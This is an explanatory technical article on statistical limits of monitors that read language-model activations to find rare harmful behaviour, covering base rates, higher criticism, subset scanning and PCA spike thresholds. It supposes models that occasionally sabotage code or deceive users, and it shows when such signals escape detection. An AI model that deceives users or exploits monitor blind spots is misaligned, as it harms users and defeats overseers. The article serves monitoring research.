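# Detecting rare harmful behaviour and hidden features in neural network activations: limits and methods

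## What does it mean to detect a rare signal in a network's activations?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of calculations, and the intermediate numbers it computes are its activations. Activation monitoring means reading these numbers to learn something about the input, or about what the network is about to do, that the output does not show or shows too late. Much of this work concerns language models, which extend a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) lists detectors that other researchers have trained on activations to find deception, high-stakes conversations, invented names and endless repetition.

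Detection is harder when the behaviour is rare. A model that sabotages its user's code once in ten thousand requests may pass every test its developers run, and the sabotage may leave a trace in the activations that nobody has looked for. Whether any method can find that trace depends on how rare the sabotage is, how much it changes the activations, how many inputs there are to examine and how much computation is available for the search.

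### Activation vectors and features

A language model is a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a list of d numbers, called the activation vector, where d is the width of the model (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model). Anyone who runs the model can record these vectors. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes using hooks, small pieces of code, to copy each layer's vector at the last token of a prompt while the model rates a patient's risk of diabetes. This gives one vector for every layer, patient and prompt.

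In large language models, a single entry of the activation vector seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A feature is a property of the input or of the network's computation that the activations represent, such as that the text is in French or that the model is about to refuse. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore models each feature as a direction, a fixed pattern across all d entries. The activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. To read a feature, one computes the vector's coordinate along the feature's direction, which is a weighted sum of the d entries.

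Researchers expect features to lie along directions because most of the arithmetic in a network consists of weighted sums, and the next layer can read such a feature in a single step. Experiments mostly support this. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count deception and harmful behaviour among the features that researchers have found as directions, in that case inside Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They also report exceptions, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle in some models, and numbers, which lie on a spiral. A search for a direction may also fail only because the researcher chose the wrong property. In a network trained on the board game Othello, a linear readout of whether a square held a black or a white piece was right only 62–75% of the time, while a readout of "my piece or yours" reached 99%.

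### Superposition and interference

A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

Feature directions overlap a little, so a readout along one of them also picks up interference from the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split this readout into the feature's own signal, the cross-talk from every other feature active on the same input, and a residual that the features do not explain. Some cross-talk is unavoidable because, by a classical bound they quote, at least one pair among M unit-length directions in d dimensions must overlap by √((M − d)/(d(M −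 1))) or more. For d = 4,096 and M = 100,000, this is about 0.015. One such overlap hardly matters, but a hundred other active features, each as strong as the one being read and overlapping it by that much, would add cross-talk of about 0.15 times the signal if their signs were random, and 1.5 times the signal if they all had the same sign.

This is manageable because few features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most k of M features are active on any input, a width of order k² log M is enough to read all of them with fixed weighted sums, and that no arrangement can work with a much smaller width. If the readout is not restricted to weighted sums, a width of order k log(M/k) is enough. In both cases, the number of features can be exponential in the width, but only if few are active together.

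A linear readout can do badly on a rare feature that a nonlinear one recovers almost perfectly. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features share a single dimension. One adds 1 and the other subtracts 1, and each is present independently with probability p. A nonlinear readout that takes a positive value to mean the first feature and a negative value to mean the second is wrong only when both are present, which has probability p². When p is 1 in 10,000, this readout leaves about 0.01% of each feature's variance unexplained. The best linear readout, a weighted sum of the activations, leaves half of it unexplained however rare the features are.

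Rarity also makes features more likely to share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. It stored only the two most important features when all five were common, but stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. They caution that it is very unclear how far such toy results carry over to real networks. If the results do carry over, the rare features that a monitor is meant to detect are the ones most likely to overlap with others.

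### A model of the signal

To ask how rare and how weak a signal can be, one needs a model simple enough to calculate with. The one used here is

x = z + bμv.

The vector x is the activation vector for one input at one layer and one chosen token, after subtracting the average and rescaling the axes so that the background z has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The background comes from everything else in the text and the network, including topic, grammar, style, and cross-talk from other features. The number b is 1 if the input carries the rare behaviour or feature and 0 otherwise, and the rate ε is the fraction of inputs for which b is 1. The hidden direction v has length 1, and the searcher does not know it at the outset. The shift μ is how far the signal moves the activation along v, in standard deviations of the background. For a model that occasionally deceives its user,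 b marks the inputs on which it does so, v is the pattern that goes with deceiving, and μ is the strength of that pattern relative to the ordinary variation between inputs.

The null model is the distribution of x when b is always 0. In the idealised version, each coordinate of z is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. Activations of trained networks depart from this, sometimes badly.

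Our recurring example has activations of width d = 4,096, n = 1,000,000 unlabelled inputs and a rate of ε = 1 in 10,000, so about 100 inputs have the signal and 999,900 do not. We leave the shift μ unspecified because we want to find out how large it must be for the signal to be detected. For brevity, we call the inputs with the signal "harmful" and the rest "harmless", but the same mathematics applies to features that cause no harm.

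If we know v, the problem has only one dimension. The coordinate of x along v is Gaussian, centred on 0 for a harmless input and on μ for a harmful one, with the same spread. Statisticians know this mixture well. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, study it with genetics in mind, where a few genes out of many thousands may differ slightly between patients and healthy people. If we don't know v, detection looks much harder. A shift of 5 is small compared with the length of the noise vector z, which is about √4,096 = 64. A random direction overlaps with v by only about 1/64, so along it a shift of 5 shrinks to about 0.08 standard deviations.

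### Four different tasks

"Finding" the signal can mean four things, and a method may achieve one but fail at the others. Detection is deciding whether the million inputs contain any signal, which a developer needs to know before deciding whether to investigate further. Localisation is deciding which inputs carry the signal, which a developer needs in order to block or review particular conversations. Recovery is finding the direction v, which can then be used to read out the signal on future inputs. Rate estimation is finding ε, which can be used to predict the number of incidents once the model has a hundred million users.

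*Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (2011) describes locating a signal as much more difficult than detecting it. Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores, with 1 in 1,000 shifted by 2, and in 100 repetitions their test separated such data well from pure noise. By a rough count, pure noise puts about 1,350 of a million scores above 3, and the shifted scores raise that to about 1,507. This excess of more than four standard deviations leaves little doubt that a signal is present. Yet if the shifted scores belong to harmful inputs, roughly nine in ten of the inputs scoring above 3 are harmless, and most of the harmful ones score below 3. These figures assume that the direction v is known, so recovering v is not enough to locate the harmful inputs unless μ is also large enough to separate the two groups.

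A good readout does not guarantee recovery either. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature's value can be readable from the activations even when the data don't determine which set of directions generated them, because different sets can explain the same activations equally well. The average score along v also leaves the rate ambiguous. It equals εμ, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a shift of 6 gives the same average as a rate of 2 in 10,000 with a shift of 3. Distinguishing them requires looking at the shape of the upper tail, where there are only a hundred or so inputs.

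### Measuring a detector

A detector in the everyday sense does localisation by giving each input a score and flagging those above a threshold. Its detection rate is the fraction of harmful inputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the fraction of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

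None of these numbers depends on ε, and that is the trouble with them. The person who has to read the flagged inputs cares about precision, the fraction of flagged inputs that are harmful. With D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

precision = εD / (εD + (1 − ε)F).

In the running example, a detector that catches 90% of harmful inputs with a 1% false-alarm rate flags 90 of the 100 harmful inputs and about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore about 0.9%. Raising precision to about 47% requires cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%.

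The Gaussian model also shows how large the shift μ must be for this performance when v is known. The threshold must be high enough to achieve the desired false-alarm rate, and μ must be 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold for 90% of harmful inputs to exceed it.

| False-alarm rate | Shift μ needed for 90% detection | AUROC at that shift | False alarms among 1,000,000 inputs | Precision |
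|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 | 0.995 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 4.4 | 0.9990 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 5.0 | 0.9998 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 5.5 | 0.99996 | about 10 | 90% |

Between the top row and the bottom one, precision goes from useless to excellent while the AUROC moves by half a percentage point. A paper that rounds its AUROC to two decimals can hide the whole difference. (The shifts in the table are also optimistic. They assume a known direction and thin Gaussian tails.)

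Detectors that run on large streams of data can produce more false alarms than correct detections when the target is rare, a problem already known in other fields. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) considers a hypothetical defence against faked video calls that stops 90% of attacks and disrupts 1% of honest calls. Its precision, the share of flagged calls that are attacks, is 47.6% if 1% of calls are attacks but only 0.9% if 0.01% are, although its AUROC is the same in both cases. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) gives a larger example from earlier work, in which a classifier searches 100 billion web pages for the 10,000 written in a rare language. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it finds 9,900 of them but also returns 10 million wrong pages, which makes the resulting collection useless.

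Benchmarks for language models have begun to state a base rate, though a high one that makes good precision easier to reach. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour, calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of harmful cases and has a precision of at least 70% when 8% of cases are harmful. A monitor that just meets both conditions has a false-alarm rate of about 2.8%. If only 1 in 10,000 cases were harmful, its precision would be under 0.3%.

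Accuracy is an even worse measure. In the running example, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time. De Negri and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real models, where a few percent of responses end in an endless loop of repetition. They wanted a warning before the loop began. A rule that fires only when a response hits its length limit had an almost perfect AUROC, but it fires too late to give that warning. In one model, their trained readouts had an AUROC above 0.96 at every layer, but the share of tokens flagged just before the loop was seven times as high at the best layer as at the worst. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks whole responses, so it is the right measure only if that ranking is what one needs.

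### How many inputs it takes to see anything

The first question is whether the sampled inputs include any cases of the rare behaviour. If the behaviour occurs independently on a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that n inputs contain no cases is (1 − ε)^n, which is close to e^(−εn) when ε is small. At ε = 1 in 10,000, a test of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no cases, and a test of 30,000 has a 5% chance. A test of a million inputs is almost certain to contain cases, and the difficulty is then recognising them.

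A developer can also use this formula to work out what a clean test proves. After n inputs with no cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the exact version to false alarms and gets a bound of 0.78 after two clean runs and 0.22 after twelve, where 3/n would give 0.25. Ten thousand clean inputs therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 10,000, and a rate of 3 in 10,000 would still mean about 300 incidents in the next million inputs. The bound also assumes that the test inputs resemble later ones and that the checker recognises every harmful case. Missing one case in ten raises the bound to about 3.3/n.

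Setting a threshold also requires many harmless inputs. Certifying with 95% confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless inputs with no alarms. Certifying a rate below 1 in 100,000, which the running example requires for 90% precision, takes about 300,000. These figures understate the difficulty, because a detector whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of raising no alarms on 30,000 inputs. Measuring that rate to within about 10%, rather than only bounding it, takes around 100 alarms and therefore about a million harmless inputs.

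The inputs used to set the threshold must also be harmless. Suppose we set the threshold so that 100 of the million unlabelled inputs in the running example exceed it. If the detector is good, most of those 100 will be harmful inputs, and the threshold will be too high to catch others like them. Large sets of inputs known to be harmless are hard to collect. De Negri and colleagues set their thresholds using ten sampled responses to each of 364 prompts, or at most 3,640 responses. That is enough for the false-alarm rates of 1% to 10% that they chose, but by the 3/n rule it could not certify a rate below about 1 in 1,200.

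The calculations so far assume one score per input, but a monitor that runs while a model writes produces one per token. If each token of a harmless response has a false-alarm probability f, and the tokens behave independently, a response of T tokens raises at least one alarm with probability 1 − (1 − f)^T. For f = 0.01% and T = 1,000, this is about 9.5%, so the million inputs of the running example would produce about 95,000 false alarms instead of 100. To get back to 0.01% per response, f has to fall to about 1 in 10 million. In the Gaussian model, that raises the threshold from 3.7 to 5.2 standard deviations. If a harmful response shifts the score at only one token, 90% detection then requires a shift of about 6.5 standard deviations rather than 5.0.

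Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so the true figure is usually lower than independence suggests, but how much lower has to be measured from data. De Negri and colleagues deal with this by counting responses instead of tokens. They pick the lowest threshold at which no more than a chosen share of healthy responses raises any alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes another remedy, used in a system built at Anthropic to block requests for help with weapons. The system averages scores over a sliding window of tokens, because otherwise one token with a spuriously high score could flag an entire text. The complete system flags 0.05% of real traffic. In the running example, that would be 500 of the million inputs, so even if all 100 harmful ones were among them, four in five alarms would be false.

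## When can a few weak anomalies be told from chance?

In the running example, a detector needs a shift of about 5 to flag 90% of the harmful inputs with a precision near one half. A smaller shift is enough to decide whether the million inputs contain any harmful ones. Statisticians have worked out how much smaller it can be in the simplest case, where the searcher knows the direction v and each input therefore gives a single score.

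### The sparse-mixture problem

The task is to tell n scores of pure Gaussian noise from a mixture in which a fraction ε of the scores are shifted by μ. Yuri Ingster found the limits of doing so in 1997, and Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, gave a practical test that reaches them. They write the rate and the shift in terms of the sample size:

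ε = n^(−β), μ = √(2r log n),

where log is the natural logarithm. A larger β means a rarer signal and a larger r a stronger one. At r = 1 the shift is about as large as the highest of n noise scores. In the running example β is 2/3, and √(2 log n) is 5.26, so μ = 5.26√r.

The hard cases have β between 1/2 and 1. The harmful inputs then number fewer than √n, which is 1,000 here, and averaging cannot reveal them. A hundred inputs shifted by 3 raise the sum of all the scores by 300, but noise alone moves that sum by about 1,000. If r is also below 1, the harmful scores don't stand out above the highest noise scores either. Whether any test works depends on the detection boundary:

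r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4,

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

A test can err by reporting a signal in pure noise or by missing a real one. Above the boundary, some tests make the probabilities of both errors approach 0 as n grows. Below it, the two probabilities add up to nearly 1 for every test, so testing is hardly better than ignoring the data.

### Where the boundary comes from

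Suppose we count the scores above a threshold √(2q log n), with q larger than r. Leaving out slowly varying factors, noise puts n^(1−q) scores above it, give or take n^((1−q)/2), and the harmful inputs add n^(1−β−(√q−√r)²). The excess outgrows the noise if

(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)² > 0.

The left side is largest at q = 4r, where it equals r − (β − 1/2). This gives the first part of the boundary. It also puts the best threshold at 2μ rather than at μ, where the harmful scores cluster. Far fewer harmful inputs score above 2μ than above μ, but the number of noise scores falls even faster. Once r exceeds 1/4, 2μ lies beyond the highest noise scores, and a threshold that high has no advantage. The best choice is then q = 1, which gives the second part.

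This argument shows that counting succeeds above the boundary, but not that every method fails below it. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (Kotekal, 2021) shows this using the Hellinger distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap. If the squared distance between the null model and the mixture is much smaller than 1/n for one score, then n scores together have almost the same distribution under both. No function of the scores can then reliably tell the two apart, however much computation it uses.

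A related calculation gives limits at a finite n. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed scores are with harmful inputs than without. Under the null model, the variance of this ratio is about exp(nε²(e^(μ²) − 1)) − 1. A test's chance of detecting the signal can exceed its false positive rate by at most half the square root of that variance. In the running example, this limit is 7 percentage points at a shift of 1, 15 points at 1.5 and 42 points at 2. So no method that has only these million scores can reliably detect a shift of 1.5.

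*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) applies this kind of second-moment calculation to audits of whether some of a benchmark's test questions were in a language model's training data. Detectability grows in proportion to the contaminated fraction but only to the square root of the number of questions, so detecting contamination that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many questions. The paper also includes a certificate of prevalence that assumes nothing about the distribution of scores, but it never gave a positive result at the sample sizes tested.

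### Why localisation needs a larger shift

A score of μ is e^(μ²/2) = n^r times as likely to come from a given harmful input as from a given harmless one. But harmless inputs outnumber harmful ones by about n^β to 1, so if r is below β, a score typical of harmful inputs is more likely to come from a harmless one. Raising the threshold makes a flagged input more likely to be harmful, but misses most of the harmful inputs. Finding most of them without false alarms outnumbering them requires r > β.

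With a million inputs, the formulas give these shifts:

| Rate | Harmful inputs | Best possible detection | Detection from the highest score alone | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | about 333 | 1.48 | 1.85 | 4.00 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 2.15 | 2.22 | 4.29 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3.11 | 3.11 | 4.80 |

In the running example, we can detect a signal once the shift reaches about 2.15, but we cannot tell which inputs carry it until the shift reaches about 4.3.

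These formulas are asymptotic, and at finite n they overstate how easy detection is. At a shift of 2.15, the recommended threshold is 4.29. On average, noise puts about 8.9 of the million scores above that threshold and the harmful inputs add 1.6, an excess of about half a standard deviation. No other threshold gives an excess of more than 0.6 standard deviations.

Counting high scores becomes useful at a shift of about 3. On average, noise puts 3.4 scores above 4.5, and the harmful inputs add 6.7. A rule that reports a signal when at least eight scores exceed 4.5 is wrong in about 2% of pure-noise samples and detects the presence of harmful inputs about 79% of the time. It would also be useful for a developer to read the ten or so inputs above the threshold, since about seven would be harmful, though the other 93 harmful inputs would score below it.

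At the localisation shift of 4.3, a detector with its threshold also set to 4.3 finds half of the 100 harmful inputs and raises about nine false alarms. It can find all 100 with no false alarms only if the lowest harmful score exceeds the highest harmless one, which requires a shift of about 8.3 according to the corresponding asymptotic formula.

### Higher criticism

We chose the threshold of 4.5 knowing that the shift was 3. A developer looking for unknown behaviour knows neither μ nor ε. Higher criticism is a test that needs neither. The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his class about a young psychologist, proud that 11 of his 250 hypothesis tests were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would have produced 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results was itself surprising. Donoho and Jin extended this from the 5% level to a whole range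 of levels, as follows:

1. Turn each score into a p-value, the probability that a noise score would be at least as high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and call the i-th one p(i).
3. For each i, compare the observed fraction of p-values up to p(i), which is i/n, with the fraction expected from noise, which is p(i). In standard deviations, the difference is √n (i/n − p(i)) / √(p(i)(1 − p(i))).
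4. Take the largest of these values over the smaller half of the p-values, and report a signal if it exceeds a critical value.

With a shift of 3 in the running example, about ten scores exceed 4.5, where the noise p-value is 3.4 in a million. Step 3 then gives (10.1 − 3.4)/√3.4, or about 3.6. Step 4 tries every threshold, so nobody has to pick 4.5 in advance.

Trying every threshold raises the statistic even when there is no signal, because it selects the largest of many noisy values. In pure noise the statistic grows like √(2 log log n), which is about 2.3 for a million scores. Donoho and Jin proved that this growth is slow enough for higher criticism to succeed everywhere above the detection boundary, but success may require enormous samples. In their example with β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, which is above the boundary, the expected excess at the best threshold is 1.64 standard deviations for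 a million scores. For ten billion it is 2.29, still below the 2.50 that the formula gives for pure noise. *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) used higher criticism to detect watermarks, which are statistical patterns hidden in a model's choice of words. Its experiments also suggested that performance may approach the theoretical optimum slowly.

In pure noise, the smallest p-value alone pushes the statistic above 10 in about one sample in a hundred, so a strict test would need a very high critical value. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend ignoring p-values below 1/n. This does not weaken the test asymptotically, and it helped considerably in their simulations.

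An alternative is to test only the highest score. When β is at least 3/4, meaning the signal is very rare, this is asymptotically as good as higher criticism. Below 3/4 it is worse, though in the running example its detection boundary is only slightly higher, at 2.22 against 2.15. The difference between testing the highest score and counting high scores can be larger in finite samples. With a shift of 3, the rule of eight scores above 4.5 detects the signal 79% of the time, while a test on the highest score with the same 2% false-positive probability detects it only about half the time. Procedures that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among flagged items, have the same detection boundary as the highest-score test, so a developer who runs one and gets no flagged inputs may still have a detectable signal in the data.

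### Scanning the activations of a language model

In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) used the higher criticism formula to search a model's activations for signs of false statements. Their method, subset scanning, had already been used on other networks. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2020) applied it to recordings altered to fool a network, and *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* (2022) applied it to the outputs of generative models.

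The scan needs a reference set of normal sentences, in this case true statements about cities, but no labelled false statements. For each test sentence and each node (one entry of the activation vector), it ranks the activation among those of the reference sentences, which gives an empirical p-value. It then searches for a group of sentences and a group of nodes that together contain more small p-values than expected by chance. Checking all possible groups would take far too long, so the search alternates between improving the choice of sentences and the choice of nodes until neither helps. The search may stop at a local optimum.

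Rateike and colleagues tested the method on BERT, a small early language model, and on OPT-6.7B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, as in the running example. They used ten test sets, each with 800 sentences, 80 of them false. On BERT, every method had a precision between 7% and 13%, where random flagging would give 10%. On layer 20 of OPT, the version of the scan that combined unusually high and unusually low activations found 60% of the false statements with a precision of 45%. A classifier trained on labelled true and false statements about other topics found 74% with a precision of 33%. On layer 24, the scan's precision rose to 69%, but it found only 42% of the false statements, and its precision varied widely between test sets.

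For a method that had seen no false statements, this is a good result. It says little about rare behaviour, however. With 80 false statements among 800, the test lies outside the sparse range altogether, since √800 is only 28. On layer 20, the reported figures imply that the scan flagged about 8% of the true statements. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of less than 0.1%. (A scan of a different mixture might select a different group, so this is only a rough guide.)

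The scan also differs from the known-direction problem in what it adds up. Its lowest significance level was 5%, so it responds to mildly unusual values at many nodes as well as to a few extreme ones. It must also find the relevant nodes, each of which may carry only a small part of a feature's shift.

### When the null distribution is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the p-values are correct. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1.01 when the developer believes it is 1. Then about 23,840 of a million pure-noise scores exceed 2, instead of the expected 22,750. That excess is more than seven standard deviations of the count, so higher criticism would detect a signal in practically every harmless sample. The same error matters less at a threshold of 4.5, where it raises the expected count from 3.4 to about 4.2.

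One remedy is to leave the moderate significance levels out of the search. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) finds that this reduces power only slightly, whereas leaving out the most extreme levels can make rare signals undetectable. In the running example, the 1% level adds little power because noise alone puts about 10,000 scores above the threshold, with a standard deviation of about 100. Even if all 100 harmful inputs exceed the threshold, they raise the count by only about one standard deviation, however large their shift.

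The far tail is also the hardest part of the distribution to estimate. Ranking scores against a reference set avoids any assumption about the shape of the noise, but with B reference inputs the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). Matching the p-value of a score of 4.5 in the Gaussian model therefore requires about 300,000 reference inputs. These must all be harmless, like the inputs used to set a threshold. Rateike and colleagues assumed theirs were, and left the effect of a few anomalies among them for later work.

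*Sparse Anomaly Detection Across Referentials* (Stoepker, Castro and Arias-Castro, 2023) describes a test that needs no reference set because it compares the inputs with each other. It takes several independent measurements of each input, ranks the inputs on each measurement, and applies a version of higher criticism to the ranks. If no input is anomalous, the distribution of the ranks depends only on the sample size, so simulation gives exact critical values for any noise distribution. In many common models, the test has only slightly less power than one that uses the true distributions. It cannot work with a single score per input, because the ranks are then always the numbers 1 to n. A developer could obtain more measurements by sampling several responses to each prompt, but this would help only if harmful prompts shift the score fairly consistently.

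Heavy tails make weak anomalies harder to detect even when the null distribution is correct. (How heavy the tails are in trained networks is a separate question.) For double-exponential noise, which has fatter tails than Gaussian noise, the boundary in the running example rises from 2.15 to about 3.3 standard deviations under Donoho and Jin's formulas. Detection from the highest score alone then requires a shift of about 6.5. Arias-Castro and Ying (2018) showed in *Detection of Sparse Mixtures* that with still heavier power-law tails, even higher criticism misses the boundary, because the noise thins out too slowly for moving the threshold outwards to help. They recommend a scan statistic, which counts scores within an interval and can pick up a small bump around μ. It reaches the boundary for both Gaussian and power-law noise.

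### When the measurements are correlated

Scores from neighbouring tokens, or from near-duplicate prompts, are not independent. *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence* (Hall and Jin, 2008) reports that quickly decaying correlation has little effect on higher criticism. Strong correlation has a larger effect. If a million scores come in runs of 100 nearly identical values, the test behaves as though it had only 10,000 scores, and it needs about 100 times as many harmful ones to perform about as well as it would if the scores were independent. Without a new critical value it would also raise false alarms, because each high noise value would come with 99 others. Strong correlation affects the maximum test less.

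Correlation can also help, because noise that neighbouring scores share can be subtracted. Hall and Jin (2010), in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, use a known correlation matrix to transform the scores so that the noise becomes independent. This makes an isolated signal stronger relative to the noise. For example, if neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further step, their formula lowers the boundary in the running example from 2.15 to about 1.66. In this sense, independent noise is the hardest case. But the gain depends on knowing the correlations and on the signal being isolated. If harmful behaviour shifts a run of neighbouring tokens together, subtracting the neighbours removes much of the signal along with the noise.

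## When does a hidden direction show up in unlabelled data?

The thresholds in the last section apply when a developer already knows v and can reduce each activation vector to a single score. A developer looking for behaviour that nobody has described does not know v. The simplest way to search for v is to look for a direction along which the activations vary more than noise alone would cause, because harmful inputs lie further out along v than other inputs and so increase the variance along it.

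### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) does this in three steps:

1. Subtract the average activation vector from each of the n vectors.
2. Compute the sample covariance matrix, a d × d table that holds, for every pair of coordinates, the average of their product.
3. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix. The first is the direction along which the data vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The eigenvalue of each is the variance along it.

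With d = 4,096, all this takes minutes on ordinary hardware, so computation is not the obstacle.

In the model x = z + bμv, the number b, which marks the harmful inputs, has variance ε(1 − ε). The signal therefore adds ε(1 − ε)μ² to the variance along v, which is practically εμ² when ε is small, and it adds nothing at right angles to v. The true covariance matrix is

I + εμ² vvᵀ,

where I is the covariance of the noise (1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere) and vvᵀ is the matrix that adds variance only along v.

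Statisticians call this the spiked covariance model, because one direction has more variance than the otherwise uniform background. *No Statistical-Computational Gap in Spiked Matrix Models with Generative Network Priors* describes the standard version, in which every input carries the signal, with a strength drawn from a Gaussian distribution. In our version, almost no inputs carry it. PCA uses only the covariance matrix, so this difference doesn't affect it. For example, a hundred inputs out of a million, each shifted by 25, add as much variance as a million inputs each shifted by 0.25 one way or the other.

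### The spectrum of pure noise

With unlimited data, every eigenvalue of pure noise would equal 1 and any added variance would be visible. In a finite sample, some directions show more variance than others by chance, and PCA picks out the largest. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes the result. If d and n are both large and n is at least d, the eigenvalues of pure noise fill the interval from a = (1 − √(d/n))² to b = (1 + √(d/n))², and their density at λ is

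√((b − λ)(λ − a)) / (2π(d/n)λ).

In the running example √(d/n) is 0.064, so the noise eigenvalues range from 0.876 to 1.132. So even if the data contain no hidden direction, some direction appears to have 13% more variance than it really has. With only 4,096 inputs, the noise eigenvalues would range from 0 to 4.

The upper edge of the noise eigenvalues is sharp. In the running example, the largest noise eigenvalue varies by only about 0.0003 from one sample to the next, according to a formula quoted in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, 2005). An eigenvalue of 1.135 would therefore be strong evidence of a signal, provided that the noise has equal variance in every direction.

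### The BBP transition

A hidden direction does not push the top eigenvalue up gradually. As long as the added variance is below a critical value, the top eigenvalue stays at the edge of the noise, just as it would with no signal. Above the critical value it separates. Researchers call this the BBP transition, after the initials of Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Writing θ for the added variance, the condition for separation is

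θ > √(d/n),

and the top eigenvalue then settles at

(1 + θ)(1 + d/(nθ)).

This expression is smallest at θ = √(d/n), where it equals (1 + √(d/n))², the upper edge of the noise eigenvalues. The eigenvalue therefore separates from the noise without a jump as θ increases past this threshold.

Baik and colleagues proved the result for complex-valued Gaussian data and conjectured that real-valued data have the same critical value. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* later determined the limits for a general class of samples. *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (Forner, Maloney and Rosenow, 2025) derives the same formula for any fixed pattern of signal added to random noise, as long as the pattern involves few directions. This version applies directly to a rare shift, because the signal can be spread over all the inputs or concentrated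 in a hundred.

Papers state the threshold either as the total variance along v or as the variance added to the noise, and the two are easy to confuse. *Central limit theorems for eigenvalues in a spiked population model* (2008), like Baik and colleagues, gives the total, 1 + √(d/n), which is 1.064 in the running example. Noise contributes 1 of this, so the threshold for the added variance is √(d/n), or 0.064. The edge of the noise, 1.132, applies instead to eigenvalues measured from the sample, which are larger than the true ones.

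Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) mix these up in *EigenTrack*, which describes a detector of hallucinations based on activation spectra. They define the spike strength as the added variance but require it to exceed 1 + √(d/n), and they call this equivalent to a true eigenvalue above (1 + √(d/n))². Taken literally, the first condition would require a shift of 103 in the running example and the second a shift of 36, while the correct figure is 25. (Their detector feeds other properties of the spectrum to a trained classifier, so its results do not depend on the formula.)

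### How large the shift must be

Since θ is about εμ², the shift μ must exceed (d/n)^(1/4)/√ε. With a million inputs, the threshold is about 2.5 when the rate ε is 1 in 100, 8 at 1 in 1,000, 25 at 1 in 10,000 and 80 at 1 in 100,000.

Above the threshold, the top eigenvector starts to point towards v. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations of large random matrices*, found that eigenvectors have a transition like that of the eigenvalues, and that both occur for many kinds of noise matrix. For the spiked covariance model, *A Guide for Sparse PCA* quotes a formula for the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one:

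(θ² − d/n) / (θ² + θd/n).

Below the threshold it is 0. For the running example, the formulas give:

| Shift μ | Added variance | Top eigenvalue | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.040 | 1.132 | 0 |
| 25.3 | 0.064 | 1.132 | 0 |
| 27 | 0.073 | 1.133 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.090 | 1.140 | 0.69 |
| 35 | 0.123 | 1.160 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.250 | 1.270 | 0.96 |

At a rate of 1 in 100, shifts a tenth as large give nearly the same figures, but the harmful inputs are much harder to pick out. Their shift along the estimated direction is μ times the cosine. At 1 in 100 and a shift of 3, this is about 2 standard deviations, which is too small to identify individual harmful inputs even though PCA has roughly recovered the direction. At 1 in 10,000 and a shift of 30, it is about 21 standard deviations, so no harmful input could be missed.

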